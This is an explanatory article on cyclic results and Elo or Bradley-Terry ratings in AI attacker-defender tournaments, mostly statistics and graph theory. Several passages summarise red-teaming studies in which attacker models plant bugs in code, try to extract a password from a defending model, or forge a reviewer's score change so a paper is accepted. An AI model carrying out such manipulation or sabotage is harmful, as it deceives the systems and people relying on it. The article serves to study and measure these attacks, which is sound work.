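# Non-transitive outcomes and rating systems in AI attacker-defender tournaments

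## What does it mean for attack and defence results to be non-transitive?

In an attacker-defender tournament, entrants are split into attackers and defenders, and each contest pairs one of each. In AI research the entrants are usually software agents built on language models. An attack may be an exploit against a program, a message meant to trick another model into leaking a password, or a bug planted in code. Results are non-transitive when the wins form a cycle, so any ranking of the entrants from strongest to weakest contradicts some of the results. Researchers and policymakers often want a single figure for which side is ahead, and a cycle of wins is the clearest case in which such a figure can mislead.

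### Tournaments, results matrices and net advantage

Organisers define a win in different ways. In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), coding agents compete in turns. The attacking agent, Red, adds a feature to a real software repository and plants a bug inside it. The defending agent, Blue, reviews the change without being told that there is a bug. Blue wins only if its revised code passes the repository's existing tests, the tests for the new feature and a sealed set of tests for the bug; otherwise Red wins. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an attacking model gets up to 15 attempts to manipulate a defending model. The attacker can learn from each failure, the defender starts afresh every time, and one success wins the battle. Allowing 15 attempts instead of one raised the share of battles that attackers won from 0–1%, depending on the defender, to 7.9–16.8%.

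With enough contests, an organiser can fill in a results matrix, a table with attackers as rows and defenders as columns. Each cell holds the attacker's chance of beating that defender. Jain and colleagues' matrix had three attackers and three defenders, with 105 battles for each pairing.

Net advantage is one number that shows whether attackers or defenders are ahead overall, and by how much. The simplest version is the average of all the cells, and attackers are ahead if it exceeds 0.5. In SWE-Duel, Blue, the defending side, won 87.9% of 1,500 turns, but part of that lead comes from the rules. Minn and colleagues admitted a bug only if a fresh session of the agent that wrote it could repair it, and they gave Blue the turn the 281 times Red failed to produce a valid task.

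Another common version subtracts one success rate from another. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches in which each team had one agent attacking the opponent's machine and one defending its own. Defending agents patched a vulnerability in 54.3% of cases, and attacking agents broke into the opponent's machine in 28.3%, a lead of 26 points for defence. The defenders' success rate falls to 23.9% if they must also keep the service running, and to 15.2% if they must do that and keep every intruder out. The researchers found no significant difference between the sides under either of these stricter definitions.

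### Who uses the number

Balassone and colleagues, from a security company and several universities, say that whether AI favours attackers or defenders affects decisions about resources and defensive architecture. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says policymakers, investors and researchers have to weigh whether a defensive use of AI brings a net security benefit. AI developers have to decide whether and when to release a model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models that decision as a game. A language model, playing a panel of security experts, estimates the AI capabilities from benchmark evidence.

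Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, also start from release decisions. They gave AI systems paired tasks, attacking and repairing the same software flaw, and subtracted the attack score from the repair score. This comparison yields the same kind of number, although no attacker meets a defender. Over five software environments with unpublished flaws, the difference averaged −0.164, in favour of attack, but ranged from −0.520 to +0.167 in individual environments. The two roles have different scoring criteria, so the size of any gap is hard to interpret, but the change of sign is a reason not to rely on the average.

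The difference between a model's repair and attack rates does not show how well it defends. In one study of 209 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 175 and successfully attacked 161, a difference of 6.7 percentage points in favour of repair, though this difference is statistically inconclusive. GPT-5.5, a newer model running with the same tools, repaired 178 and successfully attacked 201, a difference of 11.0 points in favour of attack. The two models repaired nearly the same number of vulnerabilities, so their differences diverge mainly because GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at fewer attacks.

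Opinions differ on whether one number can summarise the balance between attack and defence. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a policy report, holds that the net advantage varies from tool to tool but that people can measure and shape it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the possible changes in the balance as "both significant and difficult to measure". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects of AI and finds the field too multifaceted for a single answer. Even when results vary, an average can still be a fair summary if strong entrants are strong against everybody. Summarising the results is harder when the order of the entrants depends on whom they face.

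### From rock-paper-scissors to the four-cycle

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. For example, if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. In rock-paper-scissors, "beats" is not transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. No ranking of the three fits all of these results.

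A three-way cycle of this kind cannot occur when attackers meet only defenders. Here, one entrant beats another if it wins their pairing more than half the time. Each win in a cycle leads from an attacker to a defender or from a defender to an attacker, so returning to the starting entrant takes an even number of wins. Two wins cannot form a cycle, because two entrants cannot each beat the other. The shortest possible cycle is therefore a four-cycle, in which attacker A1 beats defender D1, D1 beats attacker A2, A2 beats defender D2, and D2 beats A1.

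This argument holds only when attackers and defenders are separate entrants. In SWE-Duel, every participant plays both roles, and whoever scores more points across both roles wins the match. Participants meet one another directly, so three-way cycles are possible.

If no pairing is an exact tie, any matrix of results that contains a longer cycle between attackers and defenders also contains a four-cycle. *Acyclic Dicolourings of Oriented Graphs* (Liu, Yang and Zhang, 2026) gives a short proof. Take a cycle of six in which A1 beats D1, D1 beats A2, A2 beats D2, D2 beats A3, A3 beats D3 and D3 beats A1. A1 and D2 are on opposite sides, so they also have a result. If D2 beats A1, then A1, D1, A2 and D2 form a four-cycle. If A1 beats D2, then A1, D2, A3 and D3 form one. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way, step by step, to a cycle of four. An analyst looking for cycles therefore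 needs to check only two attackers and two defenders at a time.

The ordinary transitivity rule can't be applied to two-sided contests, because attackers never play each other. Wong (2024), in *Tournament completions of bipartite tournaments and their augmented directed cycles*, sets out a replacement from earlier work by Das and colleagues: if A1 beats D1, D1 beats A2 and A2 beats D2, then A1 must beat D2. A set of results satisfies this rule if and only if it contains no four-cycle.

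### A worked example

The following small results matrix breaks the rule.

| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Attacker A1 beats defender D1 90% of the time, and D1 beats attacker A2 70% of the time. A2 beats defender D2 60% of the time, and D2 beats A1 80% of the time, so the results form a cycle.

The plain average is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.50, the same as in an even contest, but no pairing in the matrix is even. The closest is 0.6 to 0.4, and a defender using D1 against A1 loses almost every time.

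Averaging by row doesn't help much. A1 averages 0.55 and A2 averages 0.45, so A1 ranks first among attackers. But A1 beats D2 20% of the time, while A2 beats D2 60% of the time. An organisation that runs D2 and prepares for the top-ranked attacker would therefore neglect the one more likely to beat its defence.

### How far results can depart from a single scale

A full cycle is the extreme case. To see the milder ones it helps to begin with results that fit a single scale perfectly. The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a chance of 0.9 means odds of 9. Results are additive when the logarithm of the odds in every pairing equals an attacker score minus a defender score:

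log(p / (1 − p)) = attacker score − defender score

Elo ratings depend on this assumption, which implies that swapping one attacker for another multiplies the odds by the same factor against every defender. The first matrix in the table is additive. The next two differ from it only in A2's chance against D2, and the last is the worked example.

| Pattern | Attacker | Against D1 | Against D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
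| Additive | A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| | A2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| One order, not additive | A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| | A2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rank reversal, no cycle | A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| | A2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Four-cycle | A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| | A2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the additive matrix, A1's odds are six times A2's against both defenders (9 against 1.5, and 1.5 against 0.25). If A2's chance against D2 rises from 0.2 to 0.4, A1's odds are still six times A2's against D1 but only 2.25 times against D2. A1 is still the better attacker against both defenders, and D2 is still the harder target for both attackers. Scores fitted to such results would therefore rank everyone correctly but get some of the winning chances wrong.

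With A2's chance against D2 at 0.8, A1 does better than A2 against D1 but worse against D2. Because of this rank reversal, neither attacker can be called stronger without naming the defender. There is still no cycle, because both attackers beat both defenders. The average correctly shows which side is ahead here, but not which attacker to worry about.

Every four-cycle contains a rank reversal. A1 wins more than half the time against D1 and A2 wins less than half, while the reverse is true against D2. In the worked example, A1's odds of winning are 21 times A2's against D1 but one sixth of A2's against D2. Neither attackers nor defenders are ahead in every pairing, so which side is winning also depends on who meets whom.

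### The nested pattern

A single order exists when the results are nested, meaning that for any two attackers, one beats every defender that the other beats. In the table's "one order, not additive" matrix, A1 beats D1 and D2, while A2 beats only D1. The four entrants can be ordered A1, D2, A2, D1, with each beating every opponent that comes after it. Such an order exists exactly when there is no four-cycle, by a theorem that Wong takes from Das and colleagues. Graph theorists call this nested pattern a chain graph. *A Freeable Matrix Characterization of Bipartite Graphs of Ferrers Dimension Three* (2025) notes that a chain graph never contains two separate matched pairs, which here would mean two attackers who each beat a defender that the other cannot beat.

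Biologists have found nested tables in nature by testing many phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, against many bacteria and recording which phages infect which bacteria. *Ecological ubiquity and phylogeny drive nestedness in phages–bacteria networks* describes a nested network that runs from specialist phages to generalists. *Multi-species host range of staphylococcal phages isolated from wastewater* covers 94 phages and 123 bacterial hosts, and reports a network that is partly nested and partly modular, meaning that groups of phages specialise on separate groups of hosts. Contests between attackers and defenders therefore don't have to produce cycles, and measurement is needed to tell whether a given set does.

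Whether a matrix is nested depends on what counts as beating an opponent. The rank-reversal matrix is trivially nested at a cut-off of one half, because every attacker beats every defender. At a cut-off of 0.7, A1 beats only D1 and A2 beats only D2, which makes a four-cycle. One half is seldom the natural cut-off in security, where an intruder who gets in one time in ten may do all the damage he wants. In Jain and colleagues' matrix, the most successful attacker won only 24 of 105 battles against the most vulnerable defender, so a cut-off of one half has every defender beating every attacker and hides the differences between them.

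### Specialisation, a common cause

Suppose intruders have two methods, logging in with stolen passwords and emailing infected attachments. One defence requires a second code at login, and the other opens every attachment in a sealed environment first. The login code stops stolen passwords but not attachments, and the sealed environment stops attachments but not stolen passwords. Each method therefore beats one defence and loses to the other, which forms a four-cycle even though none of the four is weak in general. A company that can afford both defences avoids the problem, but it remains when spending on one defence leaves less for the other, or when the defender is a single AI model with a particular blind spot.

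Jain and colleagues measured a case of the latter kind. In one scenario the attacker tried to extract a password from the defending model, and in another it forged a change to a reviewer's score so that the model would accept a paper. They ran 60 battles for each pairing, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker throughout. The password attack succeeded 38 times against Claude Opus 4.6 as defender and 12 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The forgery never succeeded against Opus and succeeded 47 times against Gemini. If the two methods are treated as two attackers, majority rule gives a four-cycle in which the password attack beats Opus, Opus beats the forgery, the forgery beats Gemini, and Gemini beats the password attack.

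The rank reversal here is better supported than the cycle. In a separate replication with three attacking models, the password attack won 30 of 60 battles against Opus and 3 of 60 against Gemini, while the forgery won none against Opus and 26 against Gemini. No attack won more than half its battles against either defender, so the cycle disappears, but the two defenders still have opposite weaknesses. Jain and colleagues chose these scenarios because the first results had shown large gaps in them, so this case can't show how common such patterns are.

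A fix can be as specialised as an attack. The same researchers added a paragraph telling the defending models to prefer the original task when later additions contradicted it. Successful forgeries fell from 13 in 45 battles to none, but successful password attacks stayed at 18 in 45. Across all 21 scenarios, without that paragraph, attackers succeeded against Opus in 7.9% of battles and against Gemini in 16.8%, so Opus looks safer overall. But a company worried mainly about leaked passwords would be safer with Gemini.

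## How do Elo ratings work when attackers meet only defenders?

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game between them. Researchers now rank language models in the same way. Given a results matrix, the system produces a score for every attacker and defender, and an organiser can use those scores to work out a net advantage.

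### Predicting a contest and updating the ratings

Elo's formula for the attacker's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((defender rating − attacker rating) / 400))

An attacker and a defender with equal ratings each have a 0.5 chance of winning. The number 400 sets the scale, so an attacker rated 400 points above a defender has ten-to-one odds of winning, a chance of 0.91, and every further 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A lead of 100 points gives a chance of 0.64, and 200 points gives 0.76. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), which rates language models separately for each of ten games, puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 1648 in chess and GPT-6 Astra at 1437. By the formula, Carbon should score about 77% against Astra, with a draw counting as half a win.

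After each contest both ratings move:

new attacker rating = old attacker rating + K × (result − p)

The result is 1 if the attacker won and 0 if it lost, and the defender's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. K is the step size. With K at 32, an attacker rated 1000 gains 16 points for beating a defender rated 1000, and 24 points for beating one rated 1200, because its predicted chance of winning was only 24%. A larger K makes ratings respond faster to real changes in strength, but also makes them fluctuate more with luck.

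The order of the contests also affects the ratings. Suppose an attacker and a defender both start at 1000 and win one contest each. If the attacker wins first, it ends at 998.5, and if it loses first, it ends at 1001.5. Over thousands of contests, such differences can change a ranking, which is why *GenAI Arena* (2024), a platform for comparing generative models, fits its ratings to all the results together.

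### Fitting all the results at once

The Bradley-Terry model uses the same prediction formula, but it fits all the ratings at once, finding those that make the full set of results most probable. The calculation is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, describes each comparison as a row with +1 in one model's column, −1 in the other's and 0 everywhere else. In an attacker-defender tournament, the +1 always goes to the attacker and the −1 to the defender.

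Multiplying the regression's log-odds scores by about 174 (400/ln 10) converts them to Elo points. At the best fit, each entrant's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score raises an attacker's predicted chance of winning against every defender, so if every attacker has met every defender equally often, the attackers' scores have the same order as their average results.

Only differences between ratings affect the predictions, so an organiser has to choose a reference point for the scale. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* puts the weakest model at 0. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which compares models by the things they build, fixes the average at 1000. *The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for one another, gives 1000 to the model whose name comes first alphabetically. A rating of 1400 on one of these scales therefore cannot be compared directly with a rating of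 1400 on another.

### Separate scores for attackers and defenders

With two roles, the Bradley-Terry model is the additive formula from the previous section, with a score a_i for attacker i and a score d_j for defender j:

log-odds that attacker i beats defender j = a_i − d_j

Adding 50 points to every attacker's rating changes every prediction, unless every defender also gains 50 points, in which case none change. The data therefore determine the difference between each attacker's rating and each defender's. The attackers' net advantage is their average rating minus the defenders' average rating.

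The additive matrix in the previous section shows how this works when the model is correct. A1 beats D1 90% of the time and D2 60% of the time, while A2 beats them 60% and 20% of the time. With an overall average of 1000, the fitted ratings are 1191 for A1, 880 for A2, 809 for D1 and 1120 for D2. Attackers average 70 points more than defenders, so an attacker of average rating beats a defender of average rating 60% of the time. If an organiser set both averages to 1000 to publish separate league tables, the ratings would no longer show this 70-point difference.

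The schedule must also link all attackers and defenders through chains of matches. If half of the attackers met only half of the defenders, and the remaining attackers met only the remaining defenders, adding a constant to every rating in one group would not change the prediction for any scheduled match. Ratings therefore could not be compared between the two groups.

Many tournaments give a single rating to an entrant that plays both roles. In SWE-Duel, where agents take turns planting bugs and reviewing code, Minn and colleagues rank GPT-5.5 with the Codex tools first, at +2.82 in log-odds, and Claude Opus 4.8 with a simpler set of tools second, at +2.46. The gap is equivalent to 63 Elo points. GPT-5.5 won 11.3% of its turns as the attacker and 98.7% as the defender, while Opus won 27.3% and 88.7%. Opus therefore won more than twice as often as GPT-5.5 when attacking, but lost nearly nine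 times as often when defending. Someone choosing a code reviewer needs the defending win rate and would learn little from the single rating.

A pooled rating can't show whether attackers or defenders have a net advantage either. Every participant attacks and defends equally often, so a rule change that helped defenders would help both participants in a match. *The Token Games* also pools its roles. When a model solves its opponent's puzzle, this counts as a success in the table of solving rates, but the duel counts as a draw in the rating.

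### The condition for one scale

The two-role model makes a claim that anyone with a results matrix can check. Take two attackers and two defenders, write p11 for A1's chance against D1, p12 for A1's chance against D2 and so on, and write logit p for the log-odds. If the results are additive, all the scores cancel in this sum:

logit p11 − logit p12 − logit p21 + logit p22 = 0

The model holds exactly when the sum is zero in every such block of four cells. A matrix of three attackers and three defenders has nine cells, but the model has only five free numbers (six scores, minus one because the starting point is arbitrary), so the results must satisfy four independent conditions for the model to hold.

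In the example matrix, A1's win rates against D1 and D2 are 0.9 and 0.2, and A2's are 0.3 and 0.6. The sum is 2.20 + 1.39 + 0.85 + 0.41, or 4.84 before the terms are rounded. This means the ratio of A1's odds of winning to A2's is 126 times larger against D1 than against D2. The milder patterns in the previous section have smaller sums, 0.98 for the matrix that has a single order but is not additive and 2.77 for the rank reversal without a cycle. Sampling error alone will push the sum away from zero in real data, so a small nonzero sum does not prove that the underlying win rates are non-additive.

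### Fitting the example matrix

Suppose the four pairings in the example matrix have each taken place equally often, and often enough that luck has averaged out. The best-fitting scores give these predictions:

| Pairing | Attacker's true chance | Model's prediction | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 against D1 | 0.9 | 0.65 | right |
| A1 against D2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | right |
| A2 against D1 | 0.3 | 0.55 | wrong |
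| A2 against D2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | wrong |

With the average set to 1000, A1 rates 1036 and A2 964, a gap of 73 points before rounding. D2 rates 1071 and D1 929, a gap of 142. Attackers and defenders both average 1000, so the two sides are even under the model. Every prediction is off by 25 percentage points, and the predicted favourite is wrong in both of A2's pairings.

This problem isn't visible on a leaderboard, because the scores reproduce every entrant's total wins exactly. More contests would only narrow the error bars. The problem shows up only when someone compares predictions with results for each pairing.

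The same calculation can be run on the two attacks that Jain and colleagues tested against two defending models. The fitted ratings give the forged review score a 31% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6 and the password attack a 33% chance. In the tests, the forged score never succeeded against Opus, while the password attack succeeded 63% of the time. A security team that relied on the ratings would think Opus was about equally vulnerable to both attacks.

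### A clear order does not guarantee a good fit

Elo can predict win rates poorly even when the results contain no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three players who all meet one another. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, so the order is plainly A, B, C. But if log-odds add up, as Elo assumes, the two narrow wins imply that A should beat C only about 57% of the time. An Elo fit to equal numbers of games from each pairing predicts 67% for A over B, 64% for B over C and 78% for A over C. It ranks the players correctly, but each predicted win rate is off by 12 percentage points.

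Elo can also rank players in the wrong order. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes games in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. If player 1 wins 55% of its games against each opponent and player 2 wins 95% against player 3, player 1 averages 55% and player 2 averages 70%. Elo ranks player 2 first, although player 1 is more likely to win against either opponent.

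With separate roles, an attacker that beats every defender can also be rated below one that doesn't. Suppose A1 beats both defenders 55% of the time, while A2 beats D1 95% of the time and D2 45% of the time. A1 is the only attacker that beats every defender, but A2 gets the higher rating because it does so well against D1. Whether that ranking is a mistake depends on the question. Against a defender picked at random, A2 is more dangerous, because it wins 70% of the time on average and A1 wins 55%.

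### Where the ratings settle

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* that Elo ratings have a unique equilibrium even when results form a cycle. For any fixed schedule that links all the players and a fixed total number of points, exactly one set of ratings has an expected change of zero. Those ratings are also the Bradley-Terry fit. Individual results keep moving the ratings away from these values, but the average change is always back towards them. Hamilton et al. could not prove that the ratings' long-run distribution converges.

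In the example matrix, at the fitted ratings and with K at 32, A2 loses an average of 8 points each time it meets D1 and gains an average of 8 each time it meets D2. The two errors cancel, so A2's rating stays stable. A stable rating is therefore not evidence that the predictions behind it are right.

Hamilton and colleagues also prove that unless the results are additive, the ratings settle at values that depend on who plays whom, even if the players' winning chances stay the same. Their proof uses schedules with no loops, in which only one chain of contests connects any two players. Ratings can then fit every scheduled pairing exactly, and pairings that never happen have no influence on them.

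Their method can be applied to the example matrix by leaving out one pairing. If A1 never meets D2, A1 is rated 529 points above A2, and attackers are 226 points ahead of defenders. If A1 never meets D1, A2 is rated 311 points above A1, and defenders are 194 points ahead. Schedules that include all four pairings in unequal numbers can give any net advantage between those two figures. If the results were additive, all these schedules would give the same net advantage. An organiser can therefore reverse the sign of the net advantage here without changing any attacker or defender, which is a serious problem for the measure. Who enters the tournament also matters, as a later section explains.

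*CHSM8* (2026) presents a family of chess-playing models and rates each by its score against a single opponent, the chess engine Stockfish. CHSM8-Player-Base is rated 1890 on that scale, below two rivals rated 2001 and 2021. Those ratings imply that it should score about 35% and 32% against them, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%. A Bradley-Terry fit to all 64,746 games uses much more information, but *CHSM8* still warns that one number per model cannot capture the remaining intransitivity, and that the error margins are therefore too narrow. Ranking attacks by their success against a single reference defence carries the same risk of misranking them.

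To measure how far a set of results departs from one scale, Hamilton and colleagues split the table of log-odds into two parts. The transitive part is the closest table that scores alone could produce, and the cyclic part is whatever remains. They then take the overall size of each part, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and compute

intransitivity = (1 + size of cyclic part) / (1 + size of transitive part)

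Values above 1 mean that the cyclic part is larger. In simulated games of rock-paper-scissors between three players, the measure stayed at or below 1 when the players could choose only rock or scissors, and it rose above 1 as each player increasingly favoured a different one of the three moves. The estimate came close to the true value only after more than 1,000 games per pair, though the general pattern was visible much sooner.

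The formula assumes that every player meets every other player, so an attacker-defender matrix needs an adapted version. One adaptation splits the matrix into its closest additive table and a remainder, then takes the same ratio. For the example matrix the result is about 1.5, which means matchup effects outweigh differences in general strength. The measure requires an estimate for every pairing, and an organiser who has those estimates could publish the matrix itself.

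### How well Elo predicts when the model is wrong

The strongest argument for keeping a single rating per player comes from *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025), which first shows how badly the Elo model fits. The paper uses eight sets of real results. Six are from people playing chess, Go, Scrabble, StarCraft, tennis and Renju (a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row). The seventh is from the card game Hearthstone, with 27 types of deck as the players. The eighth is from Chatbot Arena, where people cast almost 1.5 million votes comparing answers from 129 language models.

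To test the Bradley-Terry model, researchers split each dataset at random into halves and fitted ratings to one half. If the model is right, those ratings should not improve a fresh fit of the other half, but in six datasets they clearly did. This test found no problem for Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone, so the researchers built a second test that looks for effects of particular pairings. It rejected the model for both datasets (p = 0.001 for Chatbot Arena and p < 0.0001 for Hearthstone).

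A test can reject the model even when the results contain no cycles. The model also assumes that each person's strength stays constant, but people improve. With over a million results, a test can detect departures from the model that are far too small to matter.

Tang and colleagues then used several systems, including Elo, to forecast each game from the earlier ones. They scored the forecasts by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.693. The alternatives to Elo included Glicko and TrueSkill, which also give each player one strength but track how uncertain it is. They also included a system with several numbers per player, which can represent cycles, and a simple record of each pair's earlier results against each other.

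| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Best one-strength system | Several numbers | Record of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | – |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | – |
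| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

A system with one strength per player came first in seven of the eight datasets, even though the tests had rejected the model behind Elo in all of them. Plain Elo beat the system that gives each player several numbers in five datasets. It also beat the pair records in every dataset where the two could be compared, except Hearthstone.

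The explanation is that Elo has less to learn than richer systems. A system's loss has two parts: the loss that would remain with the best possible ratings of its kind, and the extra loss from not having found those ratings yet. Richer systems reduce the first part but take longer to learn. The Renju data cover only 125,000 games among about 5,000 players, who form 12.6 million possible pairs. Nearly all pairs therefore have no recorded game, while Elo needs to estimate only 5,000 numbers. Tang and colleagues prove that if K shrinks suitably as games accumulate, Elo's average extra loss falls at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of players to games. The guarantee holds even when the model is wrong and the players change.

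With more data, systems that give each player several numbers can overtake Elo. The researchers took win rates between 888 StarCraft-playing agents from DeepMind's AlphaStar project and generated two sets of games from them, one sparse and one ten times as large. The system with several numbers did better than Elo on the larger set. It also did better on Hearthstone, where each deck had thousands of games. There was little to predict in Hearthstone, so both systems improved only slightly on a coin flip, Elo by 0.0033 and the richer system by 0.0084. Chatbot Arena had the most data per player but showed no such gain, so using one number per model seems to lose very little there.

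Hearthstone is the closest of the eight to an attacker-defender tournament, with a few distinct strategies that meet repeatedly. Jain and colleagues' matrix had nine cells and 105 battles in each, enough to place every winning chance within about ten percentage points, so the organiser doesn't need Elo to fill gaps. The argument from scarce data would apply instead to a tournament with hundreds of attacks and defences in which most pairings never take place. Even then, *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) argues that the misfit "is not benign" and is most severe when the data record only wins and losses, as attack results usually do.

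Good forecasts do not guarantee a good ranking either. Tang and colleagues construct five players with a consistent order, in which the stronger of any two does at least as well against every opponent. Player 3 plays only the weakest player, whom it beats 99% of the time, while player 2 has to play the strongest. With unlimited games, Elo's forecasts for the scheduled games are all correct, but it still rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2, who would win 60% of the games between them.

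Log loss is an average over the games played, so a rare pairing hardly affects it. That suits a chess federation, whose players mostly meet opponents of similar strength. But an attacker who has found out which defence they face can choose the attack that beats it, and may do so every time, even if that pairing was rare in the tournament.

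## How common are cycles in games that AI plays, and how are they told from chance?

Researchers have reported cycles of wins in chess, Go, StarCraft and many other games. But luck also produces cycles, even among players of identical strength, so a count of cycles means little without an estimate of how many luck alone would produce.

### Cycles that luck produces

If coin flips decided every pairing, many of the results would still form cycles. Three players have three pairings and eight equally likely sets of results, two of which are cycles, so one triple in four would be cyclic on average. Two attackers and two defenders have four pairings and sixteen equally likely sets of results, two of which are four-cycles, or one in eight. A tournament with ten attackers and ten defenders contains 45 pairs of attackers and 45 pairs of defenders, which combine into 2,025 two-by-two blocks. Coin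 flips would produce four-cycles in about 253 of them.

The number of four-cycles that include two given attackers is the number of defenders only the first beats multiplied by the number only the second beats. Adding these products over all pairs of attackers gives the actual total.

Playing more games doesn't remove chance cycles if the pairings are even. After 1,001 games per pairing, one side still has a majority in each, and one block in eight is still a four-cycle, though with much narrower margins. Rank reversals are even more common, since two equally good attackers will swap places between two defenders half the time.

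Cycles arise by chance less often when entrants differ in strength. With eleven games per pairing, the four entrants in the first section's additive matrix would form a four-cycle by chance less than once in a thousand tournaments. The figure of 253 is therefore a worst case, and a fair comparison has to account for the entrants' strengths.

### Testing four pairings

The previous section gave a sum of four log-odds that equals zero when results are additive. In real data, luck pushes the sum away from zero by an amount that depends on eight counts, the wins and losses in each of the four pairings:

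standard error = √(1/count₁ + 1/count₂ + … + 1/count₈)

Luck alone moves the sum more than two standard errors from zero only about one time in twenty. For the example matrix, the sum is 4.84. If each pairing has 20 games and the results match the true chances exactly, the standard error is 1.15, which puts the sum more than four standard errors from zero. Twenty games per pairing are enough here to reveal a matchup effect, where results depend on the particular pairing and not only on each side's general strength.

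The formula can't be used when a count is zero, and a common remedy is to add 0.5 to every count. This correction is necessary for Jain and colleagues' data because their forged review score never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6. In their replication, the corrected sum for the forgery and the password attack is 7.3, with a standard error of 1.6.

Smaller effects take more games to detect. Suppose A1 wins 60% of the time against D1 and 40% against D2, while A2 does the reverse. The log-odds around the cycle then sum to 1.62, and with n games per pairing the sum's standard error is 4.08/√n. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the sum must be 2.8 times its standard error, which takes about 50 games per pairing, or 200 in all.

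| Winning chances that cross over | Games per pairing to detect the matchup effect | Games per pairing to confirm the four-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 50 | 310 |
| 55% and 45% | 200 | 1,260 |
| 12% and 8% | 450 | no four-cycle at a cut-off of one half |

Confirming a four-cycle takes about six times as many games, because the analyst must show separately that each of the four winning chances is on the correct side of one half. The last row is closest to the low attack rates in Jain and colleagues' tournament. Successful attacks are so rare at these rates that an organiser needs hundreds of battles per pairing to detect a modest matchup effect.

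### Testing a whole matrix

An analyst who tests all 2,025 blocks of a ten-by-ten matrix at the 5% level should expect about 100 false alarms even if the results are perfectly additive. A single test of the whole matrix avoids this. It compares the additive model with a model that has a free parameter for each pairing and so reproduces every observed win rate:

G² = 2 × sum of [observed count × ln(observed count / count the additive model predicts)]

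The sum runs over the wins and losses in every pairing. If the additive model is right, G² averages roughly (attackers − 1) × (defenders − 1), because the free model has that many extra parameters. For ten attackers and ten defenders, that average is 81, and G² exceeds 103 by chance only 5% of the time. For the example matrix with 20 games per pairing, G² is 22.5 and the 5% cut-off is 3.84.

When many pairings have only a few games, these cut-offs are unreliable and simulation works better. The analyst fits the additive model, uses its predicted chances to generate 1,000 artificial tournaments with the same schedule, and counts the four-cycles in each. If the real tournament has more four-cycles than 950 of the artificial ones, luck is a poor explanation. The artificial tournaments already reflect the differences in strength between entrants, so no separate correction is needed.

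A large G² is evidence of matchup effects, which can exist without any cycle. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, separate the two by squeezing all the winning margins towards a common size before fitting Elo ratings, so that a narrow win counts nearly as much as a wide one. They prove that if all players meet one another and there are no ties or cycles, a strong enough squeeze gives ratings that pick the right favourite in every pairing. A wrong favourite after such a squeeze is therefore a sign of a cycle. In the example matrix, the squeeze leaves every entrant with one win and one loss of about equal size, so all four ratings come out nearly equal and A1's apparent lead over A2 almost disappears.

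### The spinning-top hypothesis

The best-known claim about where cycles occur is that they are most numerous among players of middling skill and become rare towards the top and the bottom (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*). If height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling, the game has the shape of a spinning top. The paper argues that middling players have distinct styles that counter one another, while the best players have few weaknesses left to exploit. It argues that cycles are also rare at the bottom because the strategies there try to lose, and there are few ways to lose to everybody.

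Czarnecki and colleagues support the claim partly with a proof that long cycles exist. In a game with many moves, strategies can use their opening moves as a code that identifies them. Each strategy then looks up its opponent in a shared table, which determines whether it plays to win or deliberately loses. Such strategies can produce any pattern of wins, including one enormous cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 of them, and Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. As they acknowledge, no sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof shows only that cycles are possible.

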